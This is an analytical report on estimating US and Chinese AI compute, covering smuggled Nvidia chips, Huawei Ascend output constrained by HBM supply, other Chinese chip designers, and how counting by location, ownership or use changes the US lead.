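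The evidence of diversion consists of indictments and investigative reports about chips that went missing or went to the wrong buyer. Epoch AI lists about 157,000 such chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases provide nearly 90% of the H100e:

- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors allege that employees of this American server maker sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China, but suggests that most of the servers did.
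- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean company bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips to rent out from data centers in Southeast Asia. In late 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them, or 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The list could overstate smuggling, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It also leaves out everything that investigators and journalists missed. A rough calculation with Epoch AI's assumptions shows how the corrections work:

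1. Epoch AI allows for between half and all of the Supermicro servers to have reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to 191,000 H100e.
2. It assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000.
3. It assumes that authorities and journalists have detected about 25% of diversion. Dividing by 0.25 gives 612,000.

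The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and across that range this calculation gives between 191,000 and 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's central value draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI thinks chip smuggling is more likely to be detected than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

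The evidence of resale comes from reporters who contacted sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal. In mid-2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and *The New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller, ranges based on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, give roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to nearly 150,000. A few very large sellers could make the total much higher.

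Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation rather than relying on midpoints. The simulation repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a distribution of possible totals.

| Estimate through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

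The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging lets an error in one partly cancel an error in the other, but only if the errors are independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and neither set covers undetected smuggling. Treating the two estimates as rival possibilities instead would give a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e. Averaging also helps explain why the combined median is close to the higher estimate despite the greater weight on the lower one. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which pulls up the median of the averages.

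### Other estimates and the mix of chips

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used this estimate for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100e. Its total through 2025 is 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million.

A single case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100e. After news of the Supermicro indictment, its analyst raised the lower limit on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%.

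The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips, and a Blackwell counts for up to eight times as much as an A100.

| Assumed mix | H100e per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024: about two-thirds H100s and H200s, the rest A100s | 76,000 |
| H100s and H200s only | 100,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025: about 30% Blackwells | 144,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025: nearly half Blackwells | 171,000 |
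| Blackwells only | 253,000 |

The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI rows show each group's median H100e divided by its median chip count. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and 480,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 chips and 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's H100e total is 54% higher because it counts 30% more chips and its chips average 19% more H100e each.

The evidence suggests that Blackwells made up a large share of the chips smuggled in 2025. The *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available chip in China while the United States was blocking H20 sales. The Supermicro indictment also describes the diversion of B200s starting in April 2025.

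For 2024, ChinaTalk counts CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but CNAS assumed that some of those chips were A100s. With CNAS's assumed mix, the estimate is about 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

Epoch AI's weight for Blackwell chips may be slightly high, because it uses the figure for GB200 systems. If all the B200s in the Supermicro case were in ordinary eight-chip servers, the case would involve 131,000 H100e instead of 141,000.

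Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At those prices, estimating the number of chips in a shipment by dividing its street value by the official price would overstate the count by 50% to 100%.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

The research firm SemiAnalysis has published the highest figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from the firm's commercial database of chip production and destinations, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

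Converting gigawatts to H100e requires assuming a mix of chips and the power each one uses. The power could be for the chips alone or for the whole data center, including servers and cooling. The table uses round figures of 1.4 kilowatts per Hopper and 2 kilowatts per Blackwell for the whole data center, or 0.7 and 1.2 kilowatts for the chips alone.

| Assumption | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center power, all Hoppers | 1.07 million | 1.07 million |
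| Data-center power, half Hoppers and half Blackwells | 0.88 million | 1.56 million |
| Data-center power, all Blackwells | 0.75 million | 1.90 million |
| Chip power only, half and half | 1.58 million | 2.79 million |

A conversion based on the world's AI chips falls inside this range. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that 15 million H100e needed over 10 GW. At that ratio, 1.5 GW would power about 2.2 million H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* uses one kilowatt per chip, which is closer to what the chips alone draw.

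If 1.5 GW refers to data-center power and half the chips are Blackwells, the SemiAnalysis figure is more than twice Epoch AI's median. But Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025, and the SemiAnalysis figure dates from November 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026, much of it imported directly into China. It reports average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia. If all $11 billion went on eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e. Adding this to Epoch AI's median gives 1.16 million, about a quarter below the 1.56 million in the table. The two estimates are therefore closer than they first appear, though some of the $11 billion probably paid for ordinary servers.

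### Customs records as a check

Trade data provides a check on smuggling estimates that is independent of indictments and interviews with sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the Supermicro case, buyers paid $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100e. At the same price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

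If most of the gap consists of AI chips, this makes a total far below Epoch AI's range unlikely. It is little help in determining whether the true figure is 300,000 or 1.6 million, because it covers one route and may include chips already on Epoch AI's list of allegations.

Countries' trade records often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Nanos and colleagues note that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan that reaches China through Malaysia would count as Taiwanese in China's records, so it would not show up in the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license, so Nanos and colleagues use high average prices to identify AI servers.

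C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records to study illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of chip diversion in six months of government records. It believes its count almost certainly understates the true volume because it includes only chips that the records explicitly mention.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has disputed that smuggling happens on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes the company's claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the same position in May 2025.

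The dispute over Megaspeed affects the estimates. Nvidia at first failed to find 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Huang said that it had counted every one. Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

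If Nvidia is right, the rough calculation from diversion evidence falls by 29%, from 612,000 to 434,000 H100e. Other allegations suggest a higher count. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That would be more than half of the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, but it is unclear how many of the 240,000 came from Megaspeed.

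Nvidia has since become more cautious. Caixin reported that its board created a committee in November 2026 to oversee national security and export controls. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean news report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Estimates of smuggling in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to 2027.

### Whether to discount a smuggled chip

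A smuggled H100 has the same peak performance as a legal one, so it should have the same weight, though its owner may not be able to use it as effectively.

ChinaTalk doubts how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. Others can do at least some repairs, since GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent shops in China that salvage parts from broken circuit boards of banned chips. Even if 10% of the chips failed each year and nobody repaired any, 81% would still work after two years. An analyst can include such losses in fleet utilization without changing the weight used to convert chip counts into compute.

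Scattered ownership limits training more than inference. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough to serve many models but not to train a leading one. Developers can also rent chips. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.

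Resale can lead analysts to count the same chip twice, though it does not reduce the chip's performance. A chip may appear in both an indictment and a report on the Chinese market, which is one reason Epoch AI averages its two estimates instead of adding them. Megaspeed's missing chips could also be counted twice, as chips smuggled into China and as chips rented abroad.

A discount of 10% or 20% for these problems would be reasonable for training large models, but no published measurement supports a particular figure. Either discount would be small compared with the uncertainty in the count, since the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

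With no discount, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's total for legal chips add up to about 1.12 million H100e at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the units but nearly 60% of the H100e. Legal chips would make up the larger share if chips were weighted by memory bandwidth. By that measure, the legal H20s alone equal 1.79 million H100s, while 466,000 smuggled chips would equal only 1.1 million even if all were Blackwells.

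## Counting Chinese-made chips

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so analysts cannot work back from its revenue as they do with Nvidia's. Instead, they start from counts of silicon wafers, logic dies and memory stacks. Counting these parts as finished chips can easily produce an estimate double the true number.

Many of the parts in Huawei's 910C aren't Chinese. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Analysts still count the 910C as a domestic chip because Huawei designed it.

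### From a wafer to a working accelerator

A chip factory prints dies in a grid on a round wafer of silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. The example below follows one wafer of 910C dies to the customer. Its yield, the share of dies that work, is hypothetical and based on the defect density in an Epoch AI illustration in which 70% of small phone dies work.

1. **Dies per wafer.** A 910C die covers about 665 square millimeters, so about 80 fit on a wafer.
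2. **Yield.** At this defect density only 18% of such large dies work, which leaves 14.
3. **Pairing.** Each 910C needs two dies, so 14 dies are enough for seven chips.
4. **Memory.** Each chip also needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, or 56 stacks for the seven.
5. **Packaging.** The assembler mounts dies and memory together, and some packages fail. With Epoch AI's assumption that 80% work, five or six chips remain.
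6. **Delivery.** Finished chips can sit in stock. Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon produced 127,673 chips in 2025 but sold 117,436.

Real yields may be better, partly because Huawei can sell dies with some faulty cores as lower-grade chips. But in this example, Huawei gains a lot from the smaller dies of the Ascend 950. About 143 dies of about 400 square millimeters each fit on a wafer, and 35% of them would work, which is enough for 25 chips, compared with seven 910Cs. Each 950 has a lower H100e weight, but the wafer would still provide more than twice as much compute.

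Factory capacity is an even less direct measure of chip output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines by the end of 2025. That is enough for 43 million 910C dies a year, which would become about 3 million finished chips at the yields in the example. SMIC also gave Ascend dies only a small part of this capacity, because smaller phone chips were better business.

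### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei nevertheless obtained about 3 million TSMC dies through a Chinese intermediary, which Epoch AI identifies as Sophgo. RAND equates these dies with about 1 million H100s. The table reconstructs that figure from the usual 16-bit specifications of the two chips that use the dies.

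| What the 3 million dies become | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 910Bs, with one die each | 3,000,000 | 970,000 |
| 910Cs, with two dies each | 1,500,000 | 1,180,000 |
| 910Cs, after losing 20% in packaging | 1,200,000 | 950,000 |
| 910Cs, if an analyst mistakes each die for a chip | 3,000,000 | 2,370,000 |

RAND's figure is consistent with any of the first three rows. The result barely depends on whether Huawei builds 910Bs or 910Cs, because a 910C has about twice the performance of a 910B and uses twice as many dies. The last row contains a counting error that doubles the total.

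Epoch AI values Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 at 710,000 H100e. Adding RAND's million H100s, which is an estimate of what the TSMC dies could become, would count most of the same silicon twice. According to SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Patel and colleagues' work, Huawei made about 1.3 million Ascends in those two years. These contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The TSMC dies alone could have supplied all of them.

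### Memory as the limit on output

By late 2025 Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimated that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US export controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

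Epoch AI's September 2026 model turns memory supply into a chip count. It puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. For the stockpile, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Together they contain 6.1 million stacks.
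3. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

Huawei smuggled in HBM during 2025, which left enough in its stockpile for another 150,000 chips and brings the 2026 total to 430,000 910Cs. The total depends heavily on the packaging yield. Step 4 would give 410,000 chips if 90% of packages worked, and 150,000 if 70% did.

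The smuggling estimate is weaker, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It assumes that two distributors of Samsung products earned their above-normal revenue by selling smuggled HBM, and converts that revenue into memory capacity at $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, though other routes might remain.

The other 2026 chips are Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 for the 950PR, half of the total, comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans, not from a calculation of memory supply. The 950PR probably uses a slower memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces in volume. For the 950DT, Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and its smaller competitor XMC will supply enough HBM for 240,000 chips, and that smuggled HBM will be enough for 80,000 more.

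The estimate for CXMT shows how much capacity can exceed output. SemiAnalysis expected the company to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches the higher rate in December, and it allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These adjustments reduce the estimate of Huawei 950DTs made with Chinese HBM to 240,000, from the nearly one million implied by 30,000 wafers a month for 12 months.

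### Why Nvidia's lead is 25 to 1 or 200 to 1

Epoch AI's ratio of roughly 25 to 1 for 2026 is Nvidia's 3.9-fold lead in the number of chips multiplied by its 6.6-fold lead in compute per chip, or 26 before rounding.

The figure of nearly 200 to 1 compares Nvidia's output with only the Huawei chips that use Chinese-made HBM. The table starts with those chips and adds the other sources of memory one at a time.

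| Memory source | Chips | H100e | Nvidia's lead with this source and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 | 190 to 1 |
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 | 46 to 1 |
| Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 | 27 to 1 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 26 to 1 |

The second row matters most because, if CXMT does supply the 950PR's memory, Huawei could make both kinds of 950 without foreign memory, and Nvidia's lead would be about 46 to 1. The 200 to 1 ratio would then overstate Nvidia's lead over what China can produce by itself. It is a better guide to the gap in chips suited to decode, which need fast memory.

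Epoch AI expects the reasons for the larger gap to change by 2028. As CXMT expands, Nvidia's lead in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold to 11-fold, while its lead in compute per gigabyte would rise from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Its overall lead would then be about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

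Recent reports cast doubt on the first row. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun producing HBM3E, an advanced version, but only in small quantities. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* puts CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

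If CXMT and XMC supplied no usable HBM in 2026, and nothing replaced it, Huawei would make 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e. Nvidia's lead would rise only to about 30 to 1. But foreign memory could fill the gap. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, and that smugglers bring it in through Hong Kong inside decoy processors. The chip count could then be right even though the split by memory source was wrong.

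### Competing estimates of Huawei's output

Forecasts for 2026 range from 250,000 Ascends to more than 5 million. Both figures come from Patel and colleagues, under different assumptions about memory. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that the available dies would be enough for over 5 million if memory were unlimited.

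McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, is based on public reports of Huawei's production. Its median case puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Its better-known figures of 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 come from a deliberately aggressive case, which doubles the number of Huawei chips.

| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | What it assumes |
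|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | Possibly counts only chips with all-Chinese parts |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | High end of public reports |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | Twice the median case |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | – | 250,000–300,000 | No foreign HBM and no slower substitute |
| Patel and colleagues, main estimate for 2025 | 805,000 | – | Stockpiled foreign HBM |
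| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | 1,175,000 | over 5,000,000 | Only the supply of dies limits output |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | All sources of memory |

The forecasts differ mainly in which memory they assume Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, so their low figure for 2026 leaves out a chip like the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips was for 2025, when most Ascend chips contained foreign parts. Epoch AI suggests the department counted only chips China could make entirely by itself, which would explain why the department's figure is a quarter of the others.

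Some of the confusion comes from applying one year's figures to another. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues give 805,000 for that year and a range similar to McGuire's for 2026. By their count, McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 was correct.

McGuire's aggressive case and Epoch AI's estimate both put Huawei near 4% of Nvidia in 2026. McGuire's 2 million Huawei chips come to about 1.3 million H100e, nearly 50% more than in Epoch AI's estimate. His total for Nvidia is also higher, which roughly offsets the difference, because he measures performance by TPP, which counts Nvidia's newest chips at their FP4 speed, and assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips instead of 5.9 million.

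The mix of chips can matter more than their number. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. SemiAnalysis's total is 15% higher in chips but about 45% higher in H100e, because a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B.

### Shipments in 2026

The market-research firm IDC counts shipments instead of parts, so its figures are a useful check. It counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. That is within 2% of both Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates, and four times the Commerce Department's.

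Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC figures cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That is plausible, since its shipments rose sharply in the second half of 2025. If they rose by the same proportion in the second half of 2026, the year's total would be at most 1.55 million.

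IDC probably defines AI chips more broadly than Epoch AI does. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, when the H20 was banned and licensed H200s had not yet arrived. That total must include weaker data-center cards, chips that came through unofficial channels, or both. If IDC also counts weaker Huawei cards, its agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence that their counts are accurate.

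News from the second half of the year points to strong demand and short supply. In September, Huawei set an earlier date for its next generation, the Ascend 960, but admitted that it could not make enough chips, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that month that the quoted price of a 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), as HBM became scarcer. Price increases this large also complicate estimates based on revenue.

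ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported in October that Huawei executive Eric Xu had said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. IDC put Nvidia ahead in the first half, with 34% of shipments to Huawei's 28%. Xu could be right about later months, or about a narrower group of chips.

CXMT's results provide little information about HBM. Its third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Its chief executive attributed the growth to greater capacity and higher prices for DRAM, the ordinary memory that makes up most of its business. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that HBM takes up less than 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026.

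### Chips from other Chinese designers

Tallies of Chinese compute often include only Huawei. ChinaTalk counted nine other designers in April 2026. The table lists ChinaTalk's cumulative totals beside IDC's shipment figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some IDC figures are approximations calculated from market shares.

| Designer | Chips to date (ChinaTalk) | H100e to date (ChinaTalk) | Shipped in 2025 (IDC) | Shipped January–June 2026 (IDC) |
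|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 265,000 | 140,000 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 | 116,000 | 80,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 116,000 | 100,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 82,000 | 60,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | – | – |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 50,000 | – |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 66,000 | – |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | – | – |
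| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | – | – |
| Total | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | | |

ChinaTalk credits Huawei with 1.25 million chips, or 701,000 H100e, which brings the domestic total to about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Leaving out the other designers would therefore omit nearly half of the chips but less than a quarter of the compute.

Some of the smaller totals are out of date. ChinaTalk's figure for Iluvatar stops in June 2025, and its figures for Enflame and Moore Threads stop at about the same time. IDC's count for MetaX in 2025 alone is more than double ChinaTalk's total for the company. However, the missing chips would add little compute. Another 41,000 MetaX chips would equal only about 10,000 H100e.

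Cambricon's chip count is the easiest to check because the company publishes unit sales. The 117,436 chips it sold in 2025 include small ones for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI removes about 7,200 of these, based on their revenue, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Adding 25,000 for 2024 gives 135,000, a fifth fewer than ChinaTalk's 170,000. At 0.26 H100e each, the 135,000 chips come to about 35,000 H100e.

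Company targets are a poor substitute for sales figures. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites, but IDC's market shares imply that it shipped only about 100,000 in the first half. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast in April that all Chinese designers would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. It put growth at 136%, which implies shipments of 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million. DIGITIMES evidently excludes many of the weaker chips that IDC counts.

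In the first half of 2026, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 chips. Using the weights given earlier, these chips equal about 67,000 H100e, a fifth of what Huawei's 572,000 chips would provide at Epoch AI's average per chip for the year. Adding a fifth to Huawei's output would reduce Nvidia's lead from 26:1 to about 22:1. But a comparison of the two countries would also have to include other American designers such as Google and AMD, which would widen the gap again.

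Adding up forecasts for individual Chinese companies may overcount chips, because the companies compete for the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028 as its rivals take more. EconoTimes reported that CXMT sent its HBM3E samples to T-Head and Cambricon in October. If CXMT makes no more HBM than Epoch AI expects, each additional stack for those companies leaves one fewer for Huawei.

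## Installed, owned or rented: whose compute is counted

Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was using the chips in Norway. The British company Nscale runs the data center, and Nscale's customer is a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Analysts could assign these B200s to three countries, depending on which of four boundaries they draw.

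| Boundary | Chips it includes | Question it answers | Where the Norwegian B200s belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Chips in a country's data centers | How much compute would the country keep if it lost access to foreign data centers? | Norway |
| Ownership | Chips a country's companies own, wherever they are | Whose companies decide who gets to use the chips? | Britain |
| Use | Chips a country's companies run for themselves or rent, wherever they are | How much AI work can those companies do now? | China |
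| Leading developers | Chips that a country's top AI labs use | How much compute can the strongest labs put into their models? | China, if ByteDance's AI developers use them |

Counting chips by where they are located gives a country's installed compute, and counting them by who uses them gives its accessible compute. For China, counting by location and counting by owner give similar totals, because Chinese companies have had little opportunity to buy advanced chips for data centers abroad. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a US license since November 2023 to send controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. Renting the same chips from a foreign owner required no license until November 2026.

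American cloud companies own large data centers abroad, so counting by ownership tends to widen the American lead. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute as American companies in 2026.

### The Institute for Progress's projection for the end of 2026

Pilz and Khan's December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, applies three of the four boundaries.

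| Boundary | Projected US lead at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location | about 11 to 1 |
| Use | 8.1 to 1 |
| Top five developers | 10 to 1 (80% range: 6 to 18) |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |

The US lead is smaller when compute is counted by who uses it than by where it is located, mainly because Chinese companies rent compute abroad. Pilz and Khan estimate that these companies rent roughly 670,000 B300-equivalents (B300e) there. That is about 2.5 million H100e if Pilz and Khan define the unit by TPP, as the institute's earlier reports do, or 1.7 million if they define it by eight-bit throughput.

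The American lead is larger for top developers than for all users, which suggests that compute is more concentrated among top developers in the United States than in China. For the ratio to rise from 8.1 for all users to 10 for the top five developers, the American five must use a share of their country's compute that is 23% larger than the share the Chinese five use of theirs. If the two shares were equal, the ratio would stay at 8.1.

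Measuring by memory bandwidth lowers the developers' ratio to 6.2, since many of China's chips have more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than American chips do. This drop is larger than the difference between any two of the boundaries.

The 80% range for developers, from 6 to 18, includes the central figures for location and use, so the projection cannot establish that American labs have a larger lead than American companies in general. It is stronger evidence that renting narrows the gap, because an error in the number of chips inside China would shift the ratios for location and use in the same direction.

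### World and American totals

Estimates of American compute usually start from Epoch AI's estimate that 20 million H100e were sold worldwide from 2022 through the end of 2025. That total is a poor estimate of American compute because it includes China's chips, other countries' chips, and chips that were not yet running.

| What is counted at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide | about 20 million |
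| Chips in operation, if installation takes one quarter | about 16 million |
| Chips in operation, if installation takes two quarters | about 12 million |
| Chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14 million |
| Chips used by the five leading American developers | about 6 million |

The delay between sale and operation matters because sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the chips sold in the last quarter made up a fifth of the total. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. The delay can be longer, though, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives them. An analyst who allows for this delay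 on the American side should also allow for it on the Chinese side, because a one-quarter delay applied only to the American side makes the American lead look a fifth smaller than it is.

The figure of 14 million comes from Epoch AI's finding that the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025. Total American ownership was higher, because the five do not include CoreWeave or xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The 71% counts chips by owner, regardless of where they are or who uses them, so Oracle's chips in Malaysia count as American even if ByteDance rents them. Epoch AI's dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. It omits the smaller Chinese designers, whose chips would add only about 1% to the world total.

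Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute each AI developer uses for research, training and running its models, whether or not it owns the chips.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
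| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their labs use. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is wide because Google does not publish how it divides its compute among these uses.

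Analysts also have to decide whether a lab's total includes the compute other companies use to host its models. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft controls the chips and shares the revenue with OpenAI. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total and estimates that including it would add about 25%. The same question arises for Chinese labs, because anyone can run their open models. An American cloud company that serves a DeepSeek model is using its own compute, so those chips do not belong in a count of what Chinese companies use.

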